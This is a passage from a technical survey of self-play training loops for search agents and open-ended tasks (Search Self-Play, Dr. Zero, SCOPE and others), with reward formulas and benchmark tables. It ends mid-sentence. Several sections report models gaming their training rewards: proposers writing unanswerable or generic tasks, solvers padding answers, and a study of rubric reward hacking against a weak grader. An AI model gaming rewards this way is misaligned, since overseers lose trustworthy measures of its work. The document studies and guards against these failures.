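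A loop like SPICE mainly trains reasoning, so the results on facts don't directly apply to it. They show that repeated training on a text leaves much of it unlearned, but they don't show that a proposer can keep finding harder problems in the text.

### Counting combinations

SPICE's 20,000 documents can provide 20,000 single-document contexts or about 200 million pairs (20,000 × 19,999 ÷ 2). At 128 contexts per step, a training loop would use every single document once in 157 steps and every pair once in about 1.6 million steps.

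This shows only that new combinations are possible. A proposer given the Tay bridge passage and the eclipse passage could ask for the sum of the year the first bridge opened and the Moon's diameter in kilometres. No single document contains the answer, 5,353. But a solver that can answer the two separate questions needs only to add the results, and it would learn almost nothing more from millions of similar questions. Two reports that give different causes for the bridge's collapse are a more useful pair, because the solver has to weigh one against the other. It may still learn most of that skill from the first few thousand such pairs.

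Useful pairs are probably a tiny fraction of the total. If each document had ten close relatives in the collection, there would be at most 200,000 related pairs, or 0.1% of all pairs. A task loop that draws two documents at random would almost never get a related pair, so it would need a way to search for them. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) use this kind of relationship in *Synthetic bootstrapped pretraining*. They train a model on how documents in a fixed collection relate to one another, and the model then writes a new text around the central idea of one document.

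## Search Self-Play and Dr. Zero: search agents that set their own questions

In Search Self-Play and Dr. Zero, the model finds its own documents. The proposer searches while it writes a question, and the solver searches while it answers. Both systems use the off-the-shelf retriever E5 and a 2018 copy of Wikipedia, which stay fixed during training. Each query returns three passages. Liu and colleagues predict that the results of a fixed search method will become routine as the solver improves. But the model can still change the results by learning to write different queries, so these systems are less static than SPICE, which draws documents at random.

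### Search-R1, the supervised agent

In *Search-R1*, Jin, Zeng and colleagues (2025) trained a model to search, using questions with known answers. The model reasons in text until it writes a query between two markers. The software then runs the query and pastes the results into the text, and the model continues, either searching again or answering. The reward is 1 if the answer exactly matches the reference and 0 otherwise. The training loss excludes the pasted passages because the model didn't write them.

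Search agents are now usually compared with Search-R1 on its seven benchmarks. Three (Natural Questions, TriviaQA and PopQA) are single-hop, meaning that one fact is normally enough to answer a question. The other four (HotpotQA, 2WikiMultiHopQA, MuSiQue and Bamboogle) are multi-hop. For example, "When did the first Tay railway bridge open?" is single-hop, while "Where was the designer of the first Tay railway bridge born?" is multi-hop, because the agent has to find the designer, Thomas Bouch, before it can look up his birthplace.

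### Checking a question against the documents behind it

*Search Self-play* (Lu, Wen and colleagues, 2025; presented at ICLR 2026) gives the proposer an answer and has it work backwards to a question. Given the answer Castle Drogo, the proposer searched for its architect, Edwin Lutyens, then for his work with the garden designer Gertrude Jekyll, and then for their garden at Hestercombe House. It then asked for the 20th-century castle in Devon designed by the architect who created that garden with Jekyll. The solver, which saw only the question, needed one search to find Lutyens and another to find the castle.

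The proposer's reward is the share of the solver's five attempts that fail, so a question with no right answer would earn the maximum reward. To prevent this, the loop gives a model the question and every passage the proposer retrieved, and the model has to answer without searching. If the model doesn't produce the original answer, the loop rejects the question.

This leaves a loophole. A proposer that had retrieved five biographies could ask who was born first, which has a clear answer among those five people but makes no sense to a solver with all of Wikipedia to search. Lu and colleagues therefore mix in unrelated passages from other questions. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, averaged over each type of benchmark:

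| Version | Single-hop | Multi-hop |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 48.2 | 36.5 |
| No check | 49.5 | 36.7 |
| Check with the proposer's passages only | 58.5 | 38.2 |
| Check with four unrelated passages added | 60.0 | 41.6 |
| Check with seven unrelated passages added | 57.8 | 35.9 |

Without the check, training achieved almost nothing. The best number of unrelated passages to add is less certain. The multi-hop score was 36.9 with one added passage, so the score falls, rises and falls again as more are added. This looks more like variation between runs than a trend.

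The method needs a good deal of outside help, although Lu and colleagues describe it as needing no supervision. The loop draws its answers from a list of 50,000 that they took, without the questions, from public training sets, including those of two of the benchmarks, Natural Questions and HotpotQA. The default checker is a 32-billion-parameter model, which is larger than most of the models they trained.

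These are the average scores on all seven benchmarks, with a model as judge:

| Starting model | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, base version | 22.3 | 48.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, instruction-tuned | 41.5 | 49.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 36.7 | 46.3 |
| Qwen3-8B | 52.5 | 56.3 |
| Qwen2.5-32B, instruction-tuned | 55.1 | 58.5 |
| Search-R1, 7B | 53.9 | 55.7 |

Much of the 26-point gain in the first row probably comes from learning to use the search tool and answer in the right format, since the instruction-tuned version of the same model starts 19 points higher. Search-R1, which was trained on real questions, scored 53.9 before any self-play, more than self-play alone achieved at this size. Self-play then raised its score slightly.

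### When only one role learns

Lu and colleagues also froze each role in turn, using the instruction-tuned 7B model. The average rose from 41.5 to 41.7 when they trained only the proposer, to 44.2 when they trained only the solver, and to 49.5 when they trained both.

In Lu and colleagues' runs with a frozen proposer, the solver's reward climbed to about 0.9 and stayed there, while its accuracy on two benchmarks rose and then fell. The solver had mastered a static distribution of tasks. When the proposer also learned, the solver's reward dipped late in training while its benchmark scores kept rising. Ratings by another model, DeepSeek-V3.2, indicate that the questions were getting harder. The retriever and corpus were the same in all of these runs, so the tasks went stale because the proposer was frozen. *Knowledge-Graph Paths as Intermediate Supervision for Self-Evolving Search Agents* (2026)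 describes the same late dip in reward in a variant of the system, and *Heterogeneous Co-Evolution Learning for Tool-Efficient Search Agents with Zero Labels* (2026) reports limited gains from a frozen proposer, with losses on some multi-hop benchmarks.

The gap between 44.2 and 49.5 may overstate the value of harder questions, because the two roles share parameters and the solver-only model also did not get the proposer's training. That training alone raised scores on single-hop benchmarks from 48.2 to 57.3, presumably because writing questions gave the model practice at searching, but it lowered scores on multi-hop benchmarks from 36.5 to 30.0.

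Almost no questions passed the filters at the start, and about half did by the end. The loop fills the gaps in each batch with stored questions and empties the store every ten steps. Starting from the base model, this gave an average of 48.7, compared with 44.4 when the store was never emptied and 42.4 when the proposer kept writing until it had a full batch of new questions. So some repetition seems to help, and a loop doesn't need wholly new material at every step.

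The supply of valid questions was also sensitive to the proposer's reward. When Lu and colleagues lowered the reward for a malformed question from 0 to −0.1, the proposer's output became more random and the share of valid questions fell towards zero. The solver's reward still rose, because the solver was practising on old questions.

The main runs lasted 150 to 200 steps, and progress slowed towards the end. Lu and colleagues attribute this partly to a limit of ten searches per attempt, but they didn't test a higher limit. At 256 answers a step, the longest run would have drawn from the list of 50,000 answers about 51,000 times, or roughly once per answer. That is too few draws to show what happens when the list runs out.

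### Dr. Zero: questions that start from a passage

*Dr. Zero* (Yue, Upasani and colleagues, 2026), released in January and revised in July, works without the list of answers. It gives the proposer a Wikipedia passage and a number of hops. The starting point in the passage counts as the first hop, and each further hop should take one search. With three hops and a passage about the first Tay bridge, the proposer might search for the designer, Bouch, and then for his birthplace, Thursby. Its question may mention the bridge but not Bouch. By default, 40% of questions have one hop, 30% two, 20% three and 10% four.

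The proposer and solver start as copies of the same model and train separately. In each round the proposer trains for 50 steps and writes a set of questions, and then the solver trains on those for 50 steps. If $k$ of the solver's $n$ attempts match the proposer's answer, the proposer earns

$$r = \frac{n-k}{n-1} \quad \text{when } 0 < k < n$$

and nothing when $k$ is 0 or $n$. It can also earn up to 0.5 for correct formatting. With five attempts, the difficulty rewards in the two systems are:

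| Correct out of five | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search Self-Play | 1 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Dr. Zero | 0 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 |

The important difference, shown in the first column, is that Search Self-Play can reward a question the solver never answers correctly, because it has already checked that the question has an answer. Dr. Zero has no such check, so it treats five failures as a sign that something may be wrong with the question. This filters out some bad questions, but a question with a wrong reference answer still earns the maximum reward if the solver gives that same wrong answer once.

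Yue and colleagues tested several changes in single-round runs with a 3-billion-parameter model. A reward that peaks when half the attempts succeed, like the one in SPICE, gave an average score of 0.295, compared with 0.304 for the reward above. Most of that gap comes from Bamboogle, which has only 125 questions. Removing the starting passage lowered the average much more, to 0.245, even though the proposer could still search. The model apparently wrote much less useful questions when it had to choose its own starting points.

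### Comparing questions with the same number of hops

Training the proposer with GRPO takes a lot of compute because GRPO compares several questions per passage, and estimating each question's difficulty takes several attempts by the solver. Writing four questions and attempting each one four times takes 4 + 16 = 20 rollouts, where a rollout is one complete run of reasoning and searching.

Dr. Zero writes one question per passage and has the solver attempt it five times, which makes 1 + 5 = 6 rollouts. It then compares each question with the others in the batch that have the same number of hops:

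$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar{r}_h}{\sigma_h}$$

where $\bar{r}_h$ and $\sigma_h$ are the average and standard deviation of the rewards for questions with $h$ hops. Suppose one-hop questions average 0.3 and three-hop questions average 0.7, both with a standard deviation of 0.2. A reward of 0.5 then gives a one-hop question an advantage of +1 and a three-hop question −1. With a single average for the whole batch, the two would get the same advantage, and the proposer would get credit for the number of hops it was told to use. Yue and colleagues found that a single average often made training fail.

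On eight H100 processors, the change cut the proposer's training time per round from 10.6 hours to 4.2. The average score was 0.326, against 0.320 with GRPO. The faster method did better on single-hop benchmarks (0.467 against 0.429) and worse on multi-hop ones (0.220 against 0.239). Unlike GRPO, it may give a question a higher reward than the others it is compared with because its passage was obscure, rather than because the proposer wrote it well.

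### Dr. Zero against Search-R1

Yue and colleagues tested Dr. Zero and Search-R1 with the same retriever and corpus, and counted only exact matches as correct. So the scores cannot be compared with those for Search Self-Play.

| Model | Agent | Single-hop | Multi-hop | All seven |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | Search-R1 | 0.408 | 0.266 | 0.327 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | Dr. Zero | 0.467 | 0.220 | 0.326 |
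| Qwen2.5-7B | Search-R1 | 0.469 | 0.321 | 0.384 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Dr. Zero | 0.477 | 0.293 | 0.372 |

With the smaller model, Dr. Zero and Search-R1 have nearly equal averages, but Dr. Zero is much better at simple questions and clearly worse at multi-hop ones. With the larger 7B model, Dr. Zero's lead on simple questions nearly disappears and Search-R1 has the higher average. The 7B figure for Dr. Zero is from the second of three rounds, which was its best.

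Retrieval alone doesn't explain Dr. Zero's results. Yue and colleagues gave the same search tool to R-Zero and to the self-questioning loop described earlier. With the 3B model, the two methods reached only 0.256 and 0.233, and more than 93% of their questions were single-hop, so access to a search engine evidently doesn't make a proposer write new kinds of question.

### A plateau after one or two rounds

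These are Dr. Zero's average scores after each round:

| Model | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.304 | 0.319 | 0.326 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.366 | 0.372 | 0.360 |

Most of the gain came in the first round of 50 solver steps. Yue and colleagues don't give a score for the untrained models with the same multi-step search, but with the results of one search, the untrained 3B model scored 0.270 and the 7B model scored 0.304. From those scores, the 3B model gained 0.034 in the first round and a total of 0.022 over the next two. The 7B model gained 0.062 in the first round and 0.006 in the second, then lost more than 0.006 in the third. Training the 3B model for 100 steps in the first round didn't help, giving a score of 0.302 compared with 0.304 after 50 steps. Rounds after the third brought little or no gain.

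The 7B model declined only on multi-hop questions, where its average fell from 0.293 to 0.275, while its single-hop average barely changed. Part of the decline is noise, since the drop on Bamboogle is only five questions. The drop on 2WikiMultiHopQA, from 0.347 to 0.319, is less likely to be noise because that benchmark has thousands of questions.

### Four explanations for the plateau

The plateau could mean that static retrieval had nothing more to offer, even though training had used little of the corpus. At 256 questions a step, three rounds of solver training use 38,400 questions. Even if each came from a different passage, they would cover less than 0.2% of the corpus's 21 million passages. The retriever could still be the limit if it kept returning similar passages or ranked the needed ones too low. The CoSearch experiments, described below, measure how much a fixed ranking reduces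 performance.

However, the proposer may hardly have used the retriever. *Dr. Free* (Qian, Liang and colleagues, 2026) reproduced Dr. Zero with two models and examined about 34,000 questions from each. With Qwen2.5-3B, the proposer wrote practically all of its supposedly multi-hop questions without searching, and 96% of the answers were already in the starting passage. With the newer Qwen3-4B, it wrote 85% of them without searching, and 84% of the answers were in the passage. The original run may have gone differently, since the multi-hop examples that Yue and colleagues print do include searches. But if their proposer behaved like this, Dr. Zero was close to SPICE with a search tool for the solver, and a better retriever would have made little difference to the questions. This behaviour would also explain why raising the share of questions labelled multi-hop from 60% to 75% didn't improve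 the scores. Qian and colleagues blame the reward, which measures whether a question is hard but not whether it needs several documents.

Falling entropy is another possible explanation. Entropy measures how evenly the model spreads its probability over possible next words. When it is low, the five attempts tend to all succeed or all fail, and the solver then has nothing to learn from. The solver's entropy did fall sharply in the first round and then stayed low. But Yue and colleagues plot it only for the 3B model, which went on improving slightly, and not for the 7B model, which got worse. Entropy would also fall if the solver had simply become good at the task.

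Some runs also had a technical fault. A model reads and writes text as numbered tokens, and in long exchanges with the search tool these numbers sometimes became inconsistent. This can happen when software converts the model's output to text and back, and splits a word differently the second time. Training then adjusts the probability of tokens the model never produced. Yue and colleagues report that the problem was more common with the 7B model and affected its proposer in round 3, when that model's score fell. The timing fits well with the fault having caused that drop, but the fault doesn't obviously explain why the 3B model slowed down.

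Finally, many reference answers may have been wrong. One of the paper's sample questions asks which formula, based on a metal's carbon equivalent, determines whether a spot weld will fail. Its reference answer is "The carbon equivalent formula". Another asks for a Melbourne footballer who played in two particular grand finals, and the reference answer is Robert Harvey, who spent his career at a different club, St Kilda.

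Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *False Frontiers*, measured the problem by rerunning the Dr. Zero loop on two newer models, Qwen3.5-4B and Qwen3.5-9B. They saved the source documents, reference answers and solver attempts, and had GPT-6 Astra judge them afterwards. In the third round, only about 74% of the reference answers were right. Between rounds 1 and 3, the share of attempts in which the solver gave the same wrong answer as the proposer rose from 0.4% to 6.1% for the smaller model and from 0.3% to 8.8% for the larger. By round 3, roughly one in twelve of the smaller model's rewarded answers was wrong, and one in nine of the larger model's. The exact figures are uncertain, because the judge could settle only 86% of cases and no human checked its verdicts. The rise over the rounds is more convincing, because the judge and its method stayed the same throughout.

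A model training on its own tasks can keep improving despite errors on this scale. R-Zero's largest model was still improving when fewer than half of its reference answers were right.

Dr. Zero's experiment can't separate these explanations. Scores would level off under any of them, and more than one cause could have contributed in the same runs. Every run used the same retriever, so the results don't show whether changing it would have helped. Yue and colleagues didn't count the token errors, repeat the third round without them, or audit the reference answers. The differences between rounds are also small, and when they repeated the final tests, the standard deviation on a single benchmark was as high as 0.033. A proper test would start from the second-round models and change one thing at a time, such as updating the retriever or repairing the token handling, with several runs of each change.

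### Later loops with the same retriever

Two later experiments kept Dr. Zero's corpus and retriever but changed how the loop scores its proposer.

Qian and colleagues' system, Dr. Free, gives the proposer a chain of linked facts from Wikidata, a public database, with a passage for each link. It then measures the probability the model assigns to the reference answer when given all the passages, and compares this with the probability under several shortcuts, such as no passages, only the starting passage or the results of a single search. Apart from a small reward for correct formatting, the proposer's reward depends only on the margin over the best shortcut. If one passage states both that Bouch designed the bridge and that he was born in Thursby, the question about his birthplace receives no more than the formatting reward.

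Chen and colleagues' method, CrossFit, splits the starting passages into two halves and trains an extra solver on each. Each extra solver scores the questions written from the half it didn't train on, so a wrong answer it learned from one passage can't affect the reward for a later question about the same passage. The main solver still trains on both halves.

| Model | Loop | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
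|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | Dr. Free | 0.354 | 0.362 | 0.375 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Dr. Free | 0.389 | 0.397 | 0.401 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | Dr. Zero, rerun | 0.391 | 0.396 | 0.400 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | CrossFit | 0.391 | 0.439 | 0.488 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | Dr. Zero, rerun | 0.417 | 0.424 | 0.428 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | CrossFit | 0.417 | 0.467 | 0.512 |

(The Qwen3.5 rows use a smaller set of questions and a more lenient match.)

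Dr. Free improved in every round, although it had the Wikidata facts as an extra source. CrossFit had no new source of facts and still gained more than eight points over a loop that had nearly stalled. The fixed retriever can't have been what held that loop at 0.400 and 0.428, although a trained one might have raised the scores further. The gain is surprisingly large for a change that affects only the proposer's reward, and an independent replication would be useful. The gain also doesn't show that wrong answers caused the near-stall, because CrossFit changes both which questions the proposer learns to write and how many of the reference answers are right.

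Chen and colleagues also tried checking the answers directly. For each question, the model answered three times with the source document and three times without it, and the loop kept the question only if the two majority answers agreed. This added less than one point, whereas the check in Search Self-Play accounted for nearly all of that system's gain. But Chen and colleagues' check left the share of correct reference answers unchanged for the smaller model and raised it by only three points for the larger one, so it did not really test how much accurate answers would help. Search Self-Play had a known answer to check against and usually used a larger model to do the checking.

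The model that scores the proposer seems to need updating. In Dr. Free, that model is normally the solver from the previous round. When Qian and colleagues kept the original model as the scorer for a second round, the solver's training reward rose, but its score on held-out questions fell from 0.363 to 0.243. With the updated scorer, the held-out score stayed at about 0.37.

*SearchMaster* (Tan, Cao and colleagues, 2026) also used a fixed retriever, but over a different collection of about 15 million documents. Its proposer gets a higher reward when even the shortest successful attempt needs many searches. In 20 rounds, with only 1,280 starting documents, a 9-billion-parameter model improved from 38.2% to 51.5% on six difficult search benchmarks, and a 27-billion-parameter model from 51.3% to 62.5%.

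## SCOPE: open-ended tasks graded against hidden documents

Search Self-Play and Dr. Zero train on questions with short answers, which the loop can check against a stored answer. Essays, plans and long explanations have no single right answer to store. *SCOPE*, released by Kwan and colleagues in May 2026, extends the loop to these tasks. A judge model writes grading criteria from a document that the solver never sees.

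SCOPE trains only the proposer and the solver. The corpus is the same 2018 copy of Wikipedia that Dr. Zero uses, the retriever is again an off-the-shelf E5 model, and the judge is a frozen copy of the starting model. Liu and colleagues argue that the verifier has to keep pace with the solver, so by their account SCOPE's three fixed parts could make it stall.

### One round

The proposer receives a document, a type of task (a long-form question, a summary, a plan or a piece of formal writing) and a number of searches to make (one to three). It searches for names that came up in earlier results and then writes a task. The judge uses the source material to write three to five criteria for a good answer. The solver sees only the task, searches for evidence and writes its answer. The judge then scores each criterion separately, giving 1 if the answer fully meets it and 0 otherwise. The answer's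 score is the share of criteria it meets.

The judge grades using the task, the answer and the criterion, but not the document. It can check a date if the criterion contains it. A false statement that no criterion covers does not lower the solver's score.

In each round, the proposer trains for 20 steps against a frozen solver. It then writes tasks until 5,120 pass the loop's filters, with at most one task per document. The solver then trains on those tasks for 20 steps.

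### What each safeguard prevents

The judge checks every task before the proposer can earn a reward for its difficulty. One check rejects tasks whose subject is ambiguous. For example, it might reject a question about "the Tay railway bridge" that doesn't say which of the two bridges it means. The other check rejects tasks unrelated to the document. Without these checks, the proposer increasingly wrote generic tasks that didn't use the document but on which the solver still got middling scores.

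A difficulty reward discourages tasks that are trivial or impossible. It replaces the share of matching answers in R-Zero's reward with $\bar{g}$, the solver's average score over eight attempts, so it peaks when $\bar{g}$ is one half. The loop also discards tasks with $\bar{g}$ below 0.2 or above 0.8 before the solver trains.

An average score of one half doesn't guarantee that the scores differ, as it does for right-or-wrong answers. Eight answers could all meet the same two of four criteria. The proposer would then earn the full reward, but the solver would learn nothing from the criteria because every attempt had the same score. Kwan and colleagues point out that the variance of the scores can't exceed $\bar{g}(1-\bar{g})$, which is largest at one half, but the variance can still be zero there. *ARISE-RL* (Zhang, Ding and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by counting an attempt as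 a success if its score passes a threshold, and rewarding the proposer most when half the attempts succeed. Eight answers with the same score would all pass or all fail, so the proposer would get no difficulty reward.

The length penalty stops the solver from padding its answers, which works because the judge tends to give longer answers higher scores. The loop multiplies the solver's score by 1 for answers of up to 1,024 tokens and by 0.05 for answers of 2,048 or more. Between those lengths, the multiplier for an answer of $n$ tokens is

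$$L = 0.05 + 0.475\left(1 + \cos\left(\pi\,\frac{n - 1024}{1024}\right)\right)$$

An answer of 1,536 tokens that meets every criterion earns 0.525, less than a short answer that meets three out of four.

Kwan and colleagues tested these safeguards on Qwen3-8B, which averaged 37.7 on their open-ended benchmarks before training. After three rounds it scored 43.1 with the full design, 37.4 without the two checks on tasks and 32.8 without the length penalty. Without that penalty, the model shortened its reasoning to make room for longer answers, and training collapsed. All three versions had similar scores through the second round, so a two-round experiment would not have shown either failure.

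### Two conditions for a lasting supply

Kwan and colleagues borrow the idea of learnable information from Liu and colleagues and give two conditions for a loop to keep supplying it. Let $d$ be the document, $q$ the task and $\mathcal{G}$ the grading criteria. The first condition is that the task depends on the document:

$$I(q; d) > 0$$

The second is that the criteria contain something from the document that the task doesn't reveal:

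$$I(\mathcal{G}; d \mid q) > 0$$

As before, $I$ measures how much one thing reveals about another. In the second condition, it measures how much the document reduces uncertainty about the criteria for a reader who already knows the task.

One invented example is a document about the town of Marrick's tide mill, which closed in 1841 because silt had filled its pond. The task is to explain why the Marrick tide mill closed, and one criterion is that the answer names silt as the cause. The first condition holds because the task could hardly have come from any other document. A task about why old industries decline could have come from thousands of documents, so $I(q; d)$ would be close to zero.

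For the second condition, suppose someone who has read only the task considers silt, fire, flood and competition from steam equally likely. That person has $\log_2 4 = 2$ bits of uncertainty about which cause the criterion will name. Reading the document removes all of it, so the gap is 2 bits. The gap would be zero if the task were to explain how silt closed the mill, because the solver could copy the answer from the question. It would also be zero if the criterion required only a clear explanation.

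Neither formula includes a term for the solver. A criterion about the colour of the mill's door would also create a gap, although the solver would learn little from finding the colour. If the solver already knew about the mill from its original training, it would have nothing to find, but the gap would still be 2 bits. The conditions may be necessary, but they don't guarantee a useful task. Kwan and colleagues don't estimate either quantity.

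### Results on 15 benchmarks

The comparison system trained the same models on about 9,000 curated prompts, with criteria from stronger models. The same frozen judge did the grading. These are average scores on eight open-ended benchmarks, including research reports, planning, health advice and creative writing, and on the seven short-answer benchmarks that Dr. Zero uses. Outside models from OpenAI graded both sets:

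| Model | Before | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Curated prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, open-ended | 24.4 | 30.9 | 33.0 | 34.8 | 33.4 |
| Qwen3-8B, open-ended | 37.7 | 39.7 | 41.9 | 43.1 | 41.5 |
| OLMo-3-7B, open-ended | 30.7 | 35.8 | 37.9 | 38.5 | 39.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, short answers | 45.9 | 52.4 | 56.4 | 59.7 | 56.3 |
| Qwen3-8B, short answers | 54.0 | 58.1 | 59.5 | 61.8 | 60.7 |
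| OLMo-3-7B, short answers | 40.0 | 42.9 | 48.0 | 49.2 | 48.6 |

SCOPE roughly matched the curated prompts on open-ended tasks and did slightly better on short answers, although it never trained on short-answer questions.

The mixture of tasks explains some of SCOPE's advantage over the curated prompts. On creative writing, Qwen3-8B improved from 24.9 to 28.4 with SCOPE and fell to 21.0 with the curated prompts. When Kwan and colleagues removed writing tasks from SCOPE, the score fell to 20.3. The curated prompts may therefore have lacked the right kind of practice, which more varied human prompts could also have supplied.

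Dropping any one of the four task types lowered Qwen3-8B's open-ended average to between 40.0 and 41.5. The full mixture's lead over the best three-type mixture grew from 0.2 points in the first round to 1.6 in the third. This supports Liu and colleagues' emphasis on new kinds of task. But people chose the four types in advance, and the loop added no others.

### Shrinking gains

Qwen2.5-7B gained 6.5, 2.1 and 1.8 points on the open-ended benchmarks in its three rounds. OLMo-3-7B gained 5.1, 2.1 and 0.6, and Qwen3-8B gained 2.0, 2.2 and 1.2. For all three models, the 20 steps of the third round added less than either earlier round. This doesn't show that gains were about to stop, or why they shrank. Part of the first round's gain has little to do with the supply of tasks, because that round also taught the models the format for searching in several steps, which they only had to learn once.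 Gains from the curated prompts also shrank over time.

Kwan and colleagues continued the Qwen3-8B run to six rounds, and the average reached 43.9, 44.4 and 44.8 in the last three. The last four gains were 1.2, 0.8, 0.5 and 0.4 points, each roughly two thirds of the one before. If that pattern continued, the average would level off near 45.6, less than a point higher. If the gains shrank more slowly, it could end well above that, and six rounds are too few to tell which would happen.

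The corpus had certainly not run out. Six rounds of solver training used at most 30,720 documents, about 0.5% of Wikipedia's six million articles.

### New documents from a frozen proposer

In another run, Kwan and colleagues froze the proposer after the first round. It kept writing new tasks for the solver, but the solver's average rose only from 39.7 to 40.5 over the next two rounds, whereas it reached 43.1 when both roles learned. New text from a fixed corpus was evidently not enough without a proposer that adapted to the solver.

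The researchers attribute this to easy tasks. By the third round, the solver's average training score was 0.71 with the frozen proposer and 0.48 with the trained one. But ease alone seems a weak explanation. If answers were graded only as right or wrong, a pass rate of 0.71 would give all eight answers in a group the same score only about 6% of the time. Scores based on several criteria may vary less, but the kind of task probably mattered as well.

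An example from the paper shows the difference. Both tasks start from a document about the *El Faro*, a cargo ship that sank in a hurricane in 2015. The first-round proposer asked which hurricane it was and how many crew members died, which the document states. The third-round proposer had found an account of the official investigation, and asked whether the loss was an unavoidable accident or a preventable failure. (Another printed example relies on a shipwreck from July 2020, which can't have come from a 2018 copy of Wikipedia, so the examples may not be exact records of training.)

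The two conditions can't explain why the frozen run slowed. If the corpus, proposer and judge are fixed, $I(q; d)$ and $I(\mathcal{G}; d \mid q)$ don't change, however much the solver learns. Kwan and colleagues say the solver closes the gap as it improves, but their formula doesn't measure what the solver knows.

### Better searches with the same retriever

The solver could have improved by finding better evidence or by making better use of it. To separate these, Kwan and colleagues combined the searches of one version of Qwen3-8B with the answers of another:

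| Searches from | Answers from | Natural Questions | HotpotQA | ResearchQA | HealthBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Round 1 | Round 1 | 68.4 | 60.9 | 47.8 | 26.2 |
| Round 1 | Round 3 | 71.1 | 61.8 | 51.3 | 27.5 |
| Round 3 | Round 1 | 69.0 | 64.5 | 50.0 | 26.6 |
| Round 3 | Round 3 | 71.9 | 65.8 | 53.7 | 28.1 |

Better searching mattered most on HotpotQA, where one search has to build on another. On the other three benchmarks, better use of the evidence contributed more. The two separate gains add up to nearly the whole improvement on all four benchmarks.

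The retriever didn't change between these rounds, so the solver got better results by writing better queries. In one example, the first-round solver searched for the Lac-Mégantic rail disaster four times in slightly different words. The third-round solver looked up the railway's safety record, the train's brakes and later regulation. A trained retriever might still have found more.

### Criteria as the bottleneck

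Kwan and colleagues also tested the judge's two jobs, writing the criteria and grading the answers, separately. They repeated the second round of solver training, using models of 4 to 32 billion parameters for one job and keeping an 8-billion-parameter model for the other. The open-ended average stayed between 41.5 and 42.2 when they changed the grader. Using the smallest model to write the criteria lowered the average by 2.8 points, while using the largest raised it by 0.5. If the standard version scored 41.9, as it did in the main run, the solver trained on the smallest model's criteria scored about 39.1, slightly worse than before the round.

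The smallest model's criteria tended to leave out facts from the document. For a task about a businessman's plan for a basketball arena, they required key events and motivations, which almost any answer on the topic would include. The 8-billion-parameter model's criteria included the project's $150 million cost and the $125,000 purchase of a team. This fits the idea that good criteria contain hidden content, but a smaller model may also write worse criteria for other reasons.

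A more direct test found a smaller effect. Huang, Chou and colleagues (2026), in *Bootstrapping Post-training Signals for Open-ended Tasks*, trained Qwen2.5-7B on its own best and worst answers to health questions that it had written from medical articles. Its HealthBench score rose from 26.7 to 29.6 when it wrote the grading criteria with the article in view, and to about 29 when it wrote them without the article. With a stronger model's judgments as the reference, it ranked the pairs correctly 85% of the time with the article and 82% without. The comparison may understate the benefit, because the model normally also sees a sample answer based on the article when it writes the criteria.

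Criteria also mattered a great deal in other experiments. In *C2* (2026), good self-written criteria raised the accuracy of a Qwen3 judge from about 61% to 75%, and poor ones lowered it to 49%. *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (2026) reports that a judge's ability matters much less once it has criteria, mostly because the criteria include the official answer.

A weak grader can still do harm over a longer run. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model on medical questions with GPT-4o-mini as the grader. A panel of three stronger models checked the criteria that the grader newly counted as met, and unanimously rejected 39% of them early in training and 65% by the end. With a stronger grader, the figure stayed between 15% and 21%. Those runs went through the training prompts five times, whereas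 SCOPE's comparison of graders lasted 20 steps, probably too few for the solver to learn a weak grader's mistakes.

Accurate grading didn't solve the problem either. In the medical run with the stronger grader, the panel preferred the trained model's answers on 86% of prompts when it used the criteria, but the untrained model's on 78% when it judged overall quality. The trained model's answers were more complete, but also longer and less accurate. SCOPE limits length, but its grading also misses errors that no criterion mentions. Its gains on short-answer benchmarks are reassuring because those benchmarks have known answers.

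Freezing the judge may also limit improvement in longer runs. *J-Zero* (Chu, Jeon and colleagues, 2026) tested this in a loop without documents, where the judge gives each answer a single score. When the judge also learned, the solver improved through all ten rounds. With a frozen judge, it kept pace for three rounds and then levelled off, finishing 1.7 points lower on tasks with checkable answers and 4.4 points lower on open-ended ones.

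J-Zero trained its judge on pairs of answers that the loop labelled without using the judge. In one kind of pair, the loop labelled an answer assembled from subtasks as better than one written in a single attempt. An outside model's judgments matched only 21% of those labels in the first round, but 70% to 80% of them later, so labels based on the loop's own structure can be mostly wrong at first.

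SCOPE improved for six rounds with a frozen judge, perhaps because each new document gave the judge new facts to use in its criteria. *EvoRubric* (2026) goes further by training one model both to answer tasks and to write the criteria, while keeping the grader frozen.

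## Agentic-R and BRIDGE: updating the retriever from the agent's own searches

None of the loops described so far trains its retriever. According to *Learning to Program Retrievals* (2026), search agents usually learn when to search and what to type, while the retrieval itself stays fixed. But researchers were training retrievers on feedback from language models well before such agents existed. *REALM* (Guu, Lee and colleagues, 2020) hid a name or date in a sentence, fetched passages and had a model fill the gap. A passage's score rose if the model gave the hidden text a higher probability with that passage than its average across the retrieved passages, and fell otherwise. *Atlas* (Izacard, Lewis and colleagues, 2022) compared four such training rules, one of which measured how much worse the prediction became when a passage was removed. *REPLUG* (Shi, Min and colleagues, 2023) left the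 language model frozen and trained the retriever to favour whichever of 20 passages most helped GPT-3 predict the next 128 tokens of a real text. Over eight models, retrieval improved prediction by 4.7% with the untrained retriever and by 7.7% with the trained one. All three methods needed the correct text for comparison, but did not need labels showing which passages were relevant.

### How Agentic-R labels passages

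A search agent makes this harder in two ways. For the question about the birthplace of the first Tay bridge's designer, for instance, a dataset would contain no reference answer to the agent's intermediate search for his name. A passage can also answer the query well and still mislead the agent, for example by naming the designer of the replacement bridge. Liu, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic-R*, deal with both problems by training the agent and the retriever in turn:

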